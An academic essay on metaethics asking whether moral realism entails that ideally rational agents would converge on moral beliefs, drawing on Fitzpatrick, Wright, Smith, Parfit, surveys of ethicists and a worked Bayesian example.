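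People who answer a survey have probably not gone through reflective equilibrium. Fitzpatrick draws on a psychological model by Chandra Sripada and Stich in which children unconsciously pick up the norms of the people around them, then apply these norms quickly and automatically without being aware of them. Conscious reasoning can correct the results, but few people bother. If this is right, studies of cultural differences mostly measure the judgments people start with, not the ones they would reach through reflective equilibrium. It would also explain how people can disagree for generations without anyone being stupid, selfish or mistaken about the facts.

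Doris and Plakias object that cultures may also disagree about the right method, and that realists need an argument for favoring their own. Fitzpatrick replies that realists shouldn't expect people to agree regardless of the methods they use. Astronomers' failure to convince astrologers, for example, doesn't undermine realism about the planets. This seems right, but realists still need a reason to trust their method other than that it leads to the moral views they already hold.

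Stich argues that reflective equilibrium wouldn't help resolve moral disagreement, because where people end up depends mostly on where they start. A southerner and a northerner who both reflected perfectly would each have a tidier version of the morality they grew up with. Fitzpatrick answers that coherence requires a person's beliefs to support and explain one another, not just avoid contradiction, and that few traditional moralities could meet that requirement without heavy revision. Moral views may also depend on non-moral ones in surprising ways. Norman Daniels thought that part of the dispute between utilitarians and followers of John Rawls might stem from different theories of what a person is. Michael DePaul thinks that people should also seek out experiences that could change their minds, through literature, art and meeting people who disagree with them.

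Fitzpatrick acknowledges that none of this shows that people would agree. He thinks philosophers haven't specified the method well enough to predict its results. He even suggests that people's poor ability to reflect may be a bigger problem for realists, since people tend to look for support for what they already believe and miss their own inconsistencies.

Rupprecht (2023), in *The Argument from Moral Disagreement*, raises a version of this worry. She argues that Fitzpatrick's explanation works only if reflective equilibrium would produce agreement, and that it probably wouldn't. She adds that if it would produce agreement only in idealised conditions, it doesn't give us the access to moral facts that these realists wanted to preserve. This second point is a serious problem for realists who think this method already gives us moral knowledge, but less of a problem for the entailment claim,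 which is only about ideal conditions. Her first point matters for both, but it is a prediction without direct evidence.

### What philosophers agree about

Philosophers who work on ethics are probably the closest we have to people who have tried to reach reflective equilibrium, so it is worth knowing whether they agree. The best-known source is the PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers most recently ran in 2020. Nearly 1,800 philosophers responded, mainly from North America, Europe and Australasia, according to Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*. In the survey, 62% accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26% toward anti-realism, according to Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*. This is disagreement about what morality is, so it doesn't show how far philosophers agree about what is right and wrong.

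Two more recent surveys asked ethicists about roughly a hundred questions, most of them practical. The first recruited mainly through philosophy blogs and drew 364 respondents with a graduate degree in philosophy. For the second, the researcher invited 136 ethicists from randomly chosen American universities and colleges, and 48 took part. On most issues there was a clear majority:

- In the first survey, 85% of those who worked on punishment thought capital punishment should be illegal.
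- Of those who worked on assisted dying and had an opinion, 78% thought that physician-assisted death was morally permissible.
- In the second survey, 98% thought that governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and everyone thought that slavery was wrong.

Among respondents to the first survey who had an opinion on abortion, 91% thought it should be legal in the first three months of pregnancy, but only 51% thought so for the last three. *Survey: bioethicists' views on bioethical issues* similarly found that 87% of respondents thought abortion was permissible. Of the 1,713 people contacted, 824 completed that survey.

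Ethicists seem to agree much less about theory. In both surveys of ethicists, respondents were divided over which general account of right action is correct. So people who disagree about why acts are wrong often agree about which acts are wrong. This agreement is a problem for anyone who argues that there are no moral facts because philosophers disagree, but it doesn't show that reflection caused it. Liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one, and most respondents were American, so they may have shared these views to begin with.

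The researcher replies that the conservatives often didn't take the conservative side. In the first survey, 55% of them thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage. But only 10% of them were pro-choice, and the second survey included too few conservatives for us to learn much from it about them.

Rupprecht argues against Leiter that the remaining disagreement doesn't show that there are no objective reasons for action. She thinks it is better explained by philosophers having different evidence. If so, they aren't in ideal conditions either, and their disagreements may not be radical.

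### What would show that a disagreement is radical?

To show this, a study would have to combine features that existing studies have only separately and add some that none has. Researchers would recruit people from cultures with different starting views and give them all the same cases, with the circumstances spelled out. The researchers would ask whether each act is permissible, not just how bad it is or how much sympathy the person who did it deserves. They would also check that participants agreed on the relevant facts and choose cases in which no participant had a stake.

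Participants would then need to reflect for a long time, perhaps months, using a method the researchers described in advance. They would hear the best arguments against their own views and the strongest evidence about the consequences. They should do much of this separately, because people who deliberate together may agree just to get along, or because one culture has more prestige. To avoid circularity, the people judging how well each participant reasoned shouldn't know what that participant concluded.

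The researchers would also have to decide beforehand how much remaining disagreement would count against convergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* suggests that convergence under ideal conditions should leave room for only minimal dissent, but gives no percentage. The trend over time would be more informative. If the gap between the groups kept narrowing as people learned and reflected more, that would suggest that distorting conditions explain much of it. If the gap stopped narrowing while people continued to reflect well, the remaining disagreement would be a good candidate for radical disagreement.

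It would still be only a candidate, because nobody in the study would be in ideal conditions, and a realist could always say that another year of reflection would have made the difference. That reply would become less convincing each time someone made it. Also, the study could only recruit humans, so even if all of them came to agree, we would learn very little about whether the Martian would agree.

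## Why would moral truth require agreement at all?

No study could show that every possible rational agent would come to agree about morality, so philosophers who think realism implies such agreement have to argue for it. Some think agreement follows from what it is for a claim to be true. Others appeal to what it takes to have a reason to do something, or to what moral knowledge requires. They don't all mean the same kind of agreement, and most of their arguments need a premise besides realism.

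### Agreement as a mark of truth

David Wiggins held that truths command convergence in favourable circumstances. As *Truth, Marks of Truth, and Conditionals* (2022) explains, he counted convergence as one of the "marks" of truth, not as a definition of it. He wanted to elucidate truth by tracing its connections with other basic ideas.

Wiggins also thought that the agreement must have the right explanation, which it wouldn't have if a tyrant had killed all the dissenters. By contrast, to explain why everyone who can add believes that 7 + 5 = 12, we would go through the sum and show that there is nothing else to think. Wiggins thought we could sometimes do the same in ethics, for example with the belief that slavery is unjust.

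The idea that truth requires agreement is attractive because, if nothing could ever persuade a doubter, it is hard to see what makes a claim correct rather than just something its supporters insist on. But some truths seem impossible to discover. Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs when he died, and we can no longer find out which. Wiggins could answer that someone in favourable circumstances, in Rome in 44 BC, could have counted them. If "favourable" circumstances can include those, though, we can infer little from his principle about how much agreement to expect from people who are less well placed.

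The moral equivalent of being in Rome is also unclear. Wiggins thought that moral judgment depends on a human sensibility, so favourable circumstances might include having feelings like ours. In that case the Martian's failure to agree with Ruth wouldn't count against the truth of her belief, and the principle would at most support agreement among humans.

*Truth, Marks of Truth, and Conditionals* doubts that convergence is a mark of truth. It proposes instead that a claim can be true or false only if different speakers can attach the same sense to it and know that they do. This requirement is much weaker than convergence, since Ruth and the Martian could understand each other perfectly and still disagree forever.

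### Cameras and wax

Crispin Wright reaches a similar link from the opposite starting point, that a claim can easily qualify as true. In *Truth in Ethics* (1995), he argues that moral claims can be true even if moral realism is false. He thinks it is enough that people hold these claims to shared standards and can deny them, suppose them and reason from them. The same goes for claims about what is funny. He makes this point again in *Science Denial, Cognitive Command and the Theory-Ladenness of Observation* (2024), where he notes that we casually call statements about taste and humour true without thinking them as objective as science.

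A realist therefore has to claim more than truth for moral beliefs. According to Wright, she has to say that they represent something, much as a photograph represents a scene. If two photographs show the same scene in incompatible ways, at least one of the cameras was faulty or misused. In the same way, a realist must hold that whenever two people's moral views conflict, at least one of those people has a defect or has made a mistake.

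In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Wright called this feature of a subject "cognitive command". A subject has it if we can know, just from the kind of subject it is, that any difference of opinion must come from different information, bad conditions such as tiredness or distraction, or a malfunction in someone, as when prejudice makes them misjudge the evidence. Wright makes an exception for vagueness, since two people can differ over whether a man is bald without either being at fault. The question of how many people are in a room has cognitive command, but the question of whether a joke is funny doesn't seem to, because two people can listen to it equally carefully and differ without either having missed anything.

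Wright uses the link between moral truth and agreement against realism. He grants that confusion, ignorance and prejudice cause many moral disagreements, but argues that the realist has to show that something of the kind causes all of them. He doubts that disagreements about sexual morality, the moral status of animals or mercy killing must involve any rational or cognitive failing.

Some critics think the cognitive command test is too easy to pass. Wright suggests that the truth of a claim about humour consists in its meeting our standards. If so, people who disagree about a joke disagree about whether it meets those standards, and one of them must have misjudged the joke or the standards, so even comedy would have cognitive command.

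But the bigger difficulty for the entailment claim is that cognitive command doesn't guarantee agreement between people who reason well. Wright allows that the fault may lie in a thinker who is "constitutionally unfit". Suppose the Martian is like a camera with a tinted lens, which works as its maker intended and gets the colours wrong every time. Giving him all the non-moral facts and removing his biases and mistakes in reasoning wouldn't correct him. Ruth could be right that he has a defect, yet they would still disagree under ideal conditions. To rule this out, a realist has to assume that ideal conditions remove every defect that could lead to a false moral belief. Wright also exempts realists who think that moral truths are entirely beyond our knowledge, so even he doesn't derive the obligation from realism alone.

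Another of Wright's tests suggests why agreement might be harder to reach in ethics. The ice on a frozen pond explains why someone believes the pond is frozen, but it also explains why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why a person slips and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. An obligation seems to explain only people's moral beliefs and what they do because of them. Wright takes this as evidence against moral realism. Even a realist who isn't persuaded might expect less convergence because of it, since someone who denies that there is ice can walk onto the pond and find out, but someone who denies an obligation can't discover it by physically running into it.

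### Reasons that everyone shares

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith thinks that normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of doing something, exist only if all fully rational agents would converge in what they want. The convergence he requires is in desires, not beliefs. He takes moral truths to be truths about what we have reason to do, so they depend on this convergence too.

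Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, sets out what Smith means by "fully rational", much of which comes from Bernard Williams. The agent has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, uses her imagination and makes no mistakes about how to achieve her ends. Smith adds that she isn't depressed or apathetic, and that she wants her desires to be coherent and justified. None of this requires her to want anything in particular. Sobel points out that the convergence thesis covers all possible agents, however different they are to begin with, and not just the people who actually exist.

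Smith argues against Humeans, who follow David Hume in thinking that a person's reasons depend on her own desires. On the version Sobel discusses, you have a reason to do something if you would want to do it after deliberating properly, even if other people who deliberated just as well would want something else. Smith thinks this view misunderstands the concept of a reason, and Sobel finds two arguments for this claim in the book.

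One of Smith's arguments is about disagreement. We assume that when you say there is a reason to do something and I deny it, we are talking about the same thing. If reasons varied from person to person, Smith says, you would be talking about reasons-for-you and I about reasons-for-me, and we would not be disagreeing.

Sobel replies that we can both be talking about the same person's reasons. Suppose we are arguing about whether Anna has a reason to change jobs. On the Humean view, we are arguing about what Anna would want if she deliberated properly, and one of us may be wrong. The answer may be hard to find, but there is a fact of the matter, as there is about what red wine does to the body.

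Smith's other argument is that without convergence, a person's reasons would depend on the desires they happened to start with. He calls these "an entirely arbitrary matter", and arbitrary facts don't seem able to justify anything. Sobel considers two readings of this. If Smith means that people can't take their own desires seriously once they see them as arbitrary, he is mistaken, because there are plenty of sincere Humeans. If he means that such desires don't really provide reasons, he is assuming what he needs to prove. Sobel could be perfectly rational without preferring chocolate ice cream, but he sees nothing confused in thinking that his preference gives him a reason to choose it.

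He then considers an agent who does everything Smith recommends but finds that other rational agents have ended up with different desires. Taken literally, Smith's view implies that she has no reasons at all, not even to avoid pain or to choose a flavour she likes over one that disgusts her. If the Martian is fully rational and still enjoys his sport, then on this view Ruth has no reason to take her hand out of a fire. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, and so would most people.

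He suggests a more modest version, on which an agent has a particular reason only if all rational agents would converge on the corresponding desire. Ruth could then lose only her reason not to be cruel and keep her reason to avoid the fire, provided that the Martian would want to avoid it himself. Sobel rejects this too, because the lone lover of chocolate would still have to accept either that chocolate doesn't benefit her more or that she has no reason to seek the benefit. Smith can answer this objection about tastes, because he counts a person's tastes as part of her circumstances, and rational agents might agree about what to do in those circumstances. The answer doesn't work for people's deeper ideals.

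I think Sobel successfully answers the claim that there could be no reasons without convergence, but he makes a concession that matters more for ethics. He accepts that Humeans probably can't make sense of reasons that apply to all rational agents as such, and gives moral reasons as an example. Smith seems to be right that if reasons come from what we would want after deliberating well, and moral reasons are reasons that everyone has, then moral reasons require some desire that everyone would share.

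However, many realists would reject the first of those assumptions. Derek Parfit thought we have a reason not to cause pain because of what pain is like, whatever we would want after deliberating. On his view, the Martian can have a reason that would never move him, so Smith's argument rests on a false assumption. It is also doubtful that Smith's own view is realism in the full sense, since it makes moral truth depend on what idealised versions of us would want.

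### Agreement and the ability to know

Although Parfit didn't think that reasons depend on desires, he was more worried about disagreement than most realists. The review of *On What Matters* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts the high hopes at the end of his earlier book with the work of an older philosopher "very conscious of the disagreements among his peers". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he defends what he calls the Convergence Claim. It says that we and others would have similar normative beliefs if everyone met these conditions:

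- They knew all the relevant non-normative facts.
- They used the same normative concepts.
- They understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully.
- No distorting influence affected them.

The claim covers all normative beliefs, including beliefs about what we have reason to want for ourselves, and requires only that people's beliefs be similar. Parfit treats it as a prediction that could turn out to be false, and he spends much of the book arguing that moral theories and philosophers that seem to conflict are closer than they appear.

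Parfit thought that we recognise normative truths by thinking about them, not by perceiving them or inferring them from observations. If many people would still deeply disagree with us under ideal conditions, we would have to believe that we can recognise these truths and they can't, though they know as much and have thought as hard. Parfit saw no way to justify thinking that we are so special. If nobody else has a better claim to this ability, we have no good reason to think that anyone can recognise normative truths. He concluded that we couldn't then rationally believe that there are any.

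This argument links convergence to knowledge. If people failed to converge, there could still be moral truths, but nobody could rationally be a realist of Parfit's kind. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that moral truth entails convergence, but it would still be a serious problem for Parfit.

Parfit's opponents could question whether Ruth has no grounds for thinking that she is better placed than the Martian. People with normal colour vision aren't arrogant to believe that they can see something colour-blind people can't. But they can prove it, for instance by sorting ripe fruit from unripe at a distance and letting someone else taste it. Ruth has no comparable test that doesn't rely on the disputed belief. Parfit's worry therefore seems to me serious for anyone who thinks that we know moral truths by intuition alone.

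Requiring everyone to use the same normative concepts is reasonable, but it also lets Parfit discount his critics. *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?* objects that his strategy requires him to show that everyone who seems to disagree with him either lacks the concepts needed to disagree or doesn't really accept their own view. Mackie and Williams apparently fall into the first group. Discounting critics this way makes the Convergence Claim easier to defend but also weaker. For example, a Martian who lacks Parfit's concept of a reason can't be a counterexample to the claim, but he won't agree with Ruth either.

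### Putting agreement into the definition

Other philosophers connect moral truth to agreement by adding to the thin definition of moral realism, which *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* calls the lowest common denominator of realist views.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Boyd adds epistemic access, the ability to find out the moral truths, to the definition of moral realism. For him, a moral realist holds that moral statements are true or false, largely independently of our opinions. The realist also holds that ordinary moral reasoning, together with scientific and everyday reasoning about facts, is in many circumstances a reliable way to get and improve approximate moral knowledge. Boyd was extending scientific realism to ethics, and scientific realists typically think both that things such as electrons exist and that science gives us knowledge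 of them.

If Boyd's kind of realism is true, we should expect a fair amount of agreement, because people who keep using a reliable method on the same questions should usually reach similar answers. But the method is reliable in many but not all circumstances, and its results are approximate. It is also our method, and Boyd's definition leaves open whether the Martian, who may start from different moral opinions and revise them differently, has a reliable one too. And a philosopher who accepts only the thin definition can say that Boyd has joined two claims without showing that one follows from the other.

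Lukas Gloor, who writes about metaethics on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to connect moral truth with agreement. He finds it surprisingly hard to say what it would mean for morality to be part of reality and not just of our opinions. His best answer is that moral reality would be what causes ideal reasoners to agree. He says he doesn't understand what "true" would mean for a morality that even the best reasoners would get wrong under the best conditions. He also thinks such a truth would be pointless in practice, because nobody could act on it. Wright makes the related point that if moral thinking is irredeemably parochial, there is little consolation in believing in real moral facts that some cultures, perhaps including ours, must miss.

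The practical point seems right, but it doesn't show that a hidden moral truth is impossible. We understand the claim about Caesar's hairs, although it is no use to anyone. Gloor could reply that we know how someone might once have counted the hairs, whereas nobody can describe what it would be like to discover a moral truth that ideal reflection misses. This is a fair challenge to realists who believe in such truths, but it isn't a proof, because a being who could detect those truths might be able to describe discovering them.

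Gloor admits that his definition is unusual and that it was partly a choice, made because he wanted a realism that would make a difference to how people try to do good. He also acknowledges that it has problems, since small changes in what counts as ideal conditions might change the result, and reasoners might agree only because they happen to share the same values.

Gloor's version of convergence requires wide agreement on a single theory of which outcomes are better than others, among reasoners who have had every kind of help, including advice from a superintelligent AI. But it requires this only of philosophically inclined people who already approach morality from some kind of impartial standpoint. In Gloor's view, a Martian who reasoned flawlessly and cared only about his own amusement would be answering a different question. Even among the people he has in mind, Gloor doesn't expect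 agreement, least of all about population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes that contain different numbers of people. He therefore calls himself an anti-realist.

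## What has to be added to moral realism before agreement follows?

Wright, Smith and Parfit each needed something besides realism to connect moral truth with agreement. In her 2010 article, McGrath argues more generally that we have no reason to think rational and informed people would agree about morality if realism were true, and that realists have to accept only trivial claims about convergence.

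A convergence claim is trivial when its conditions already include getting morality right. "Everyone who knows all the moral truths agrees about morality" is true in the same way as "everyone who knows how many hairs Caesar had agrees on the number", and neither helps us predict what anyone would come to believe. The triviality is harder to notice when ideal conditions are said to remove every defect that could lead to a false moral belief, but agents in those conditions also have no false moral beliefs by definition.

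If we define the ideal conditions without referring to moral truth, the claim that agents would agree under them is no longer trivial, but the definition of realism doesn't support it.

There may still be conditions that lead every agent to the moral truth without mentioning it. For example, instructions for counting the people in a room don't mention the number, but anyone who follows them gets it right. Whether ethics has such conditions depends on what moral truths and the agents are like, so a defender of the entailment claim has to argue that it does.

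### The argument written out

Ruth and the Martian are both in ideal conditions, and both ask whether causing pain for amusement is wrong. The argument that they would agree goes like this:

1. *Realism.* Some moral claims are true, independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them.
2. *Shared meaning.* Ruth's moral words and the Martian's pick out the same properties, so the two are asking the same question.
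3. *Single answer.* Each moral question has exactly one correct answer.
4. So there is exactly one correct answer to the question they are both asking (from 2 and 3).
5. *Access.* Humans and Martians are both kinds of agent that can find out the correct answer.
6. *Correction.* In ideal conditions, a rational agent of a kind that can find out the correct answer will come to accept it, whatever it believed to begin with.
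7. So Ruth and the Martian will both accept the correct answer (from 4, 5 and 6).
8. The same reasoning applies to any rational agents and any moral question, so all rational agents would converge in ideal conditions.

If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. But the argument doesn't need realism, because line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3 alone. A constructivist, who thinks moral truths come from us, could reject realism, accept the other four premises and reach the same conclusion.

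Moral realism seems to make it more plausible that each moral question has a single answer, since we usually expect questions about an independent subject to have one. But it doesn't seem to help show that all rational agents could find those answers, because the less moral facts depend on us, the harder it is to explain how every kind of mind could discover them.

We can check whether the argument needs each of the four added premises by imagining a world where that premise is false but realism and the other three are true.

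### Worlds where realism is true and agents don't converge

Suppose Ruth's word "wrong" picks out the property of causing needless suffering, while the Martian's nearest word picks out the property of breaking a promise. Acts have these properties whatever anyone thinks. Ruth says that causing pain for amusement is wrong. The Martian, who has promised his victims nothing, uses his own word to say that it isn't, and both are right. Each could learn the other's word and accept the other's sentence, but the Martian would still not share the belief that Ruth acts on. The two never contradict each other, so they fail to converge without disagreeing.

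Philosophers dispute what it would take for beings of different origins to mean the same thing by "good". *Normative realism* asks whether realists can explain how people who disagree deeply about normative questions still refer to the same property, without appealing to the judgments those people would ideally converge on. If realists can't, the argument for agreement is circular, because we would have to know that Ruth and the Martian would end up agreeing before we could know that they were asking the same question.

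In a different world, Ruth and the Martian are asking the same question, but only Ruth can answer it. Wrongness is a real property of acts, and humans have a faculty that detects it when they think carefully. Martians have no such faculty, perhaps because it depends on human feelings. The Martian knows every non-moral fact, including how Ruth's moral beliefs arise, but she can't prove to him that those beliefs are reliable. He sees no reason to think his sport is wrong and concludes that it isn't.

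Rowland (2017), in *The significance of significant fundamental moral disagreement*, argues that moral facts must be accessible to some possible agent. Rowland thinks this lets us draw conclusions about what moral facts there are from disagreement among agents in idealised conditions. If this is right, a realist can't believe in moral facts that no possible mind could detect, and disagreement in ideal conditions matters more than McGrath allows. But for realism to entail agreement, every rational agent would need access to the moral facts, not just some possible agent. In the world just described, Ruth has access to them, so Rowland's requirement is met, but the Martian still disagrees with her.

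Moral truths could also leave some questions open. Suppose causing pain for amusement is objectively wrong, and everyone who thinks carefully comes to believe this, but nothing settles whether a small harvest shared equally is better than a larger one shared unequally. Ruth prefers the equal harvest and the Martian prefers the larger one, and neither has missed anything. Realism is true here because it requires only that there be some moral truths.

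It is less clear that their disagreement would last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement asks whether competent inquirers would notice that such a question has no determinate answer and stop holding confident views about it. If Ruth and the Martian both noticed, they would agree that there is no fact about which harvest is better. They would go on disagreeing only if it could be reasonable to hold a view that the moral truths allow but don't require. Someone who believes that more than one moral outlook is correct might think it could be.

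A defender of the entailment claim could use this to weaken the premise about single answers. She could count "there is no fact about this" as the correct answer to some questions and say that agents with access would converge on that too. This would make the premise easier to accept but access harder to achieve, since agents would have to discover which moral questions have no fact to settle them as well as what the moral facts are.

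### How starting points can survive the evidence

In the last of the four worlds, Ruth and the Martian mean the same thing, there is one right answer, and both kinds of agent can find it. They disagree because they started in different places, and good reasoning doesn't bring them together.

*Ideal Disagreement* (2010) explains why flawless reasoners might not doubt themselves when they find that they disagree. When two ordinary people get different results, each has reason to suspect a mistake in reasoning. But suppose both agents are logically omniscient, so that they know everything that follows from what they believe and are certain that they haven't made such a mistake. Their disagreement then comes from something more fundamental, such as different views about whether the badness of pain varies with the phases of the moon. The disagreement may draw their attention to a coherent alternative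 they had neglected, but it isn't a sign that either has reasoned badly.

Bayesian reasoning makes this more precise. A Bayesian assigns a probability to a claim before seeing the evidence, called a prior, and updates it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The rule is simplest when we use odds:

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false)

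Agents A and B are considering the principle that any creature's pain matters morally, however unlike us the creature is. A is fairly sure of it and starts at odds of 4 to 1. B thinks it is almost certainly false and starts at 1 to 1,000. They then consider ten intuitions about particular cases, such as the intuition that it is wrong to torment an octopus. Both think each intuition is three times as likely to occur if the principle is true as if it is false. If they treat the intuitions as independent evidence, each agent multiplies their odds by 3 ten times, which is a factor of 59,049.

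The table gives this result, along with what happens if B treats the intuitions differently or starts at zero.

| Agent | Starting odds | Effect of each intuition | Odds after ten intuitions | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to 1 | 3 to 1 for | 236,196 to 1 | 99.9996% |
| B | 1 to 1,000 | 3 to 1 for | about 59 to 1 | 98.3% |
| B, reading the intuitions the opposite way | 1 to 1,000 | 3 to 1 against | 1 to about 59 million | almost zero |
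| B, starting at zero | 0 | 3 to 1 for | 0 | 0 |

When A and B read the evidence the same way, B comes to accept the principle. B still thinks it is probably false after six intuitions but probably true after seven, and after ten both are confident that it is true. A's odds are still 4,000 times B's, but this hardly matters once both are close to certainty. This is the best case for the correction premise, since ordinary evidence was enough to correct B's very bad starting point.

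The multiplication assumes that the ten intuitions are independent. If they all came from the same upbringing, they would be weaker evidence. In the extreme case, they would count as a single intuition, and B's probability would rise only from 0.1% to 0.3%.

A more serious problem arises when A and B disagree about what the intuitions show. Perhaps B thinks that people are so sentimental about animals that a strong intuition in an animal's favour usually means that the animal's pain doesn't matter. B then takes each intuition as evidence *against* the principle, and every new case drives them further apart, even though B is considering the evidence and following the rule. If A and B disagreed about whether a thermometer was reliable, they could compare it with another thermometer or test it in boiling water. To test whether an intuition is reliable, they would need some other way of telling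 which acts are wrong, and they may disagree about that too.

If B starts by giving the claim a probability of zero, no amount of this kind of evidence will change that, because zero times 59,049 is still zero. Requiring rational agents to give a nonzero starting probability to any claim that might be true would solve this problem, but B could still treat the intuitions as evidence against the claim.

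We could also say that anyone who thinks this way about intuitions, or gives the principle such low odds, isn't rational. That would make rationality substantive, meaning that it rules out some starting values as well as some ways of reasoning. This view may be right, and philosophers disagree about whether a fully rational agent could have monstrous values. But the more moral truth we require agents to start with, the closer we get to the trivial claim.

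Reflective equilibrium, like Bayesian reasoning, doesn't seem to guarantee agreement. According to Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, Thomas Kelly and McGrath argued in 2010 that neither method would secure agreement among philosophers, though they left open that some other method might. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* reports a model of a community whose members use reflective equilibrium. The model guarantees that each agent reaches an equilibrium and puts numerous constraints on how the agents deliberate, but it was still surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. The model doesn't establish what real people would do after years of reflection, but it shows that individuals can all make their views coherent without coming to agree.

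Helton questions whether lasting agreement would be a good sign. She describes two large communities of philosophers that have each lasted for centuries or longer. In one, nearly everyone agrees about the core questions, including how we should live, and argues only about details. In the other, philosophers never settle anything for long. She finds it obvious that the first community has fallen short of some philosophical ideal, while the second might be flourishing. She argues that we should trust this reaction, because otherwise we would have to think that our philosophical methods are hopeless however well we use them.

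Helton's argument does little to weaken the correction premise. She is deliberately neutral about which areas of philosophy it applies to, so ethics may not be one of them. The first community may also seem wrong to us because we suspect its members are closed-minded, and ideal conditions would exclude closed-mindedness. We don't think mathematicians are dogmatic for agreeing about addition.

### What realists lose if they predict nothing

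A realist can reject any of the four added premises and remain a realist. Davis uses "divergentism" to mean the view that moral claims can be true, relativism is false, and deep disagreement is possible. Davis says several philosophers have committed themselves to this view without saying so.

This position is consistent, but it has a drawback that provides the best reply to McGrath. Besides defending their view against disagreement, many realists cite agreement as evidence for it. Smith, whom Hassan discusses, thought that moral argument tends to lead people to agree, and that the best explanation is that they are converging on moral truths that aren't at all obvious. Michael Huemer argues similarly from the spread of liberal values such as the moral equality of persons. If realism gives us no reason to expect agreement, it is hard to see how agreement could support it.

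By the rule for updating odds, moral agreement raises the odds on realism only if it is more likely when realism is true. If the worldwide abolition of slavery was just as likely whether or not there are moral facts, it leaves the odds unchanged, and so would ten more such changes. But if agreement is more likely when realism is true, a lack of agreement must lower the odds. According to Hassan, Huemer accepts this and says that if we saw no convergence in ethics over centuries or millennia, we would have reason to doubt that there are objective moral facts.

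How much this matters depends on why someone is a realist. For Smith and Huemer the loss would be considerable. Enoch gives disagreement almost no weight against realism, and he can give agreement almost no weight in its favour without weakening his case, as long as his other reasons for being a realist are good.

Realists can also avoid much of the loss without accepting the entailment claim. Agreement can support realism even if realism doesn't guarantee it, just as a cough is evidence of a cold even though not every cold causes one. Realism by itself may not make agreement any more likely, since the moral facts might be hidden, but most realists also believe that humans can discover some of them. Someone who holds both views should expect humans, though not necessarily the Martian, to come to agree about some moral questions as they become better informed and less biased. She can count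 it in her favour if they do, but must count it against her if they don't. This evidence bears on the two beliefs together, so if humans failed to agree, she could keep her realism and give up the belief that they can discover moral facts.

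## Could a fully rational agent have monstrous or bizarre values?

Philosophers use "rational" in two senses. Someone who is certain that animals' pain doesn't matter may be irrational in one sense but just wrong in the other.

*Procedural* rationality depends on how well someone reasons, not on which values they start with. *Substantive* rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are. If the fact that an act would hurt someone counts against doing it, an agent who gives that fact no weight is substantively irrational, even if his beliefs and aims fit together perfectly.

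Fogal, in *Rational Requirements and the Primacy of Pressure*, describes one of the two senses of rationality as responding correctly to the reasons one *has*. In this sense it is irrational to believe you are smarter than Einstein, because you have strong evidence against it. You could make the belief consistent with your other beliefs by deciding that Einstein was a fraud and that physicists are covering for him, but you would still be ignoring your evidence. If you don't know that your soup is poisoned, there is a reason not to eat it, but you don't have that reason. This matters less under ideal conditions, since agents then know all the non-moral facts.

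Whether moral realism implies that all rational agents would agree depends heavily on what "rational" means. If it means procedurally rational, the claim is a bold prediction, because agents could start with any values and would still have to end up agreeing. If it means substantively rational, some of the agents who might have disagreed don't count as rational. Philosophers have imagined agents who reason perfectly but have terrible or ridiculous values to see how much this choice matters.

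### Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagines an idealised version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants other people to suffer as much as possible. This Caligula has no false beliefs and makes no mistakes in logic. If a victim tells him she is in agony, he agrees with her and sees her agony as a sign that he is achieving what he wants.

It is hard to see what argument could change his mind. He already knows what his victims feel, so describing it to him won't help. He also doesn't have to make an exception for himself, since he might think that everyone should try to make others suffer and that his enemies are right to try to make him suffer.

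The entailment claim is about beliefs, so Caligula's aims alone don't make him a counterexample. He could believe that torture is wrong and not care. To disagree with Ruth, he has to believe that torture isn't wrong, but he seems able to hold that belief as coherently as he holds his desire for people to suffer.

Kantian philosophers have tried to show that a fully rational agent can't have monstrous values. Christine Korsgaard argues, roughly, that anyone who acts for reasons treats their aims as worth pursuing because they have chosen them, so they must value their own capacity to choose, and therefore the same capacity in other people. If this is right, a Caligula who pursues suffering has made a mistake in reasoning, and procedural rationality would lead every agent to at least part of morality. But Caligula can answer that he values *his* capacity to choose, just as a parent can value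 her own child without valuing every child equally. He can also say that he pursues suffering because he thinks it is good, not because he chose it. Korsgaard would have to show that both answers are inconsistent, which seems difficult.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

Some people think Caligula is evil but not irrational. Derek Parfit's famous example is a man who harms only himself. The man cares equally about all his future pains and pleasures, except those on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain next Wednesday. He doesn't think pain hurts less on Tuesdays, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

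Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, which quotes his description of the man, gives the natural explanation that if the man were fully rational, he would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is.

Sharon Street defended Parfit's imagined man in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She is a constructivist who thinks that a person's reasons depend on their existing values and what follows from them. She thinks the man seems irrational because Parfit describes him so briefly, so she tries to imagine him in detail. Richard Chappell, a realist, sets out her two versions of the man in "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009).

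In one version, which fits Parfit's description, the man's indifference ends when Tuesday begins. On Monday he schedules an agonising operation for the next day to avoid a lesser pain later in the week, and at midnight he starts trying to get out of it. It is almost as if someone else takes over his body every Tuesday. This makes our reaction hard to interpret, because we may be objecting to what he does to the Tuesday man rather than to a flaw in the Monday man's reasoning.

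In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, also doesn't mind pain when Tuesday comes, perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history. He still feels it, but he stays calm, like a Buddhist monk detaching himself from the pain of hot coals. It seems odd but sensible for Indy to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

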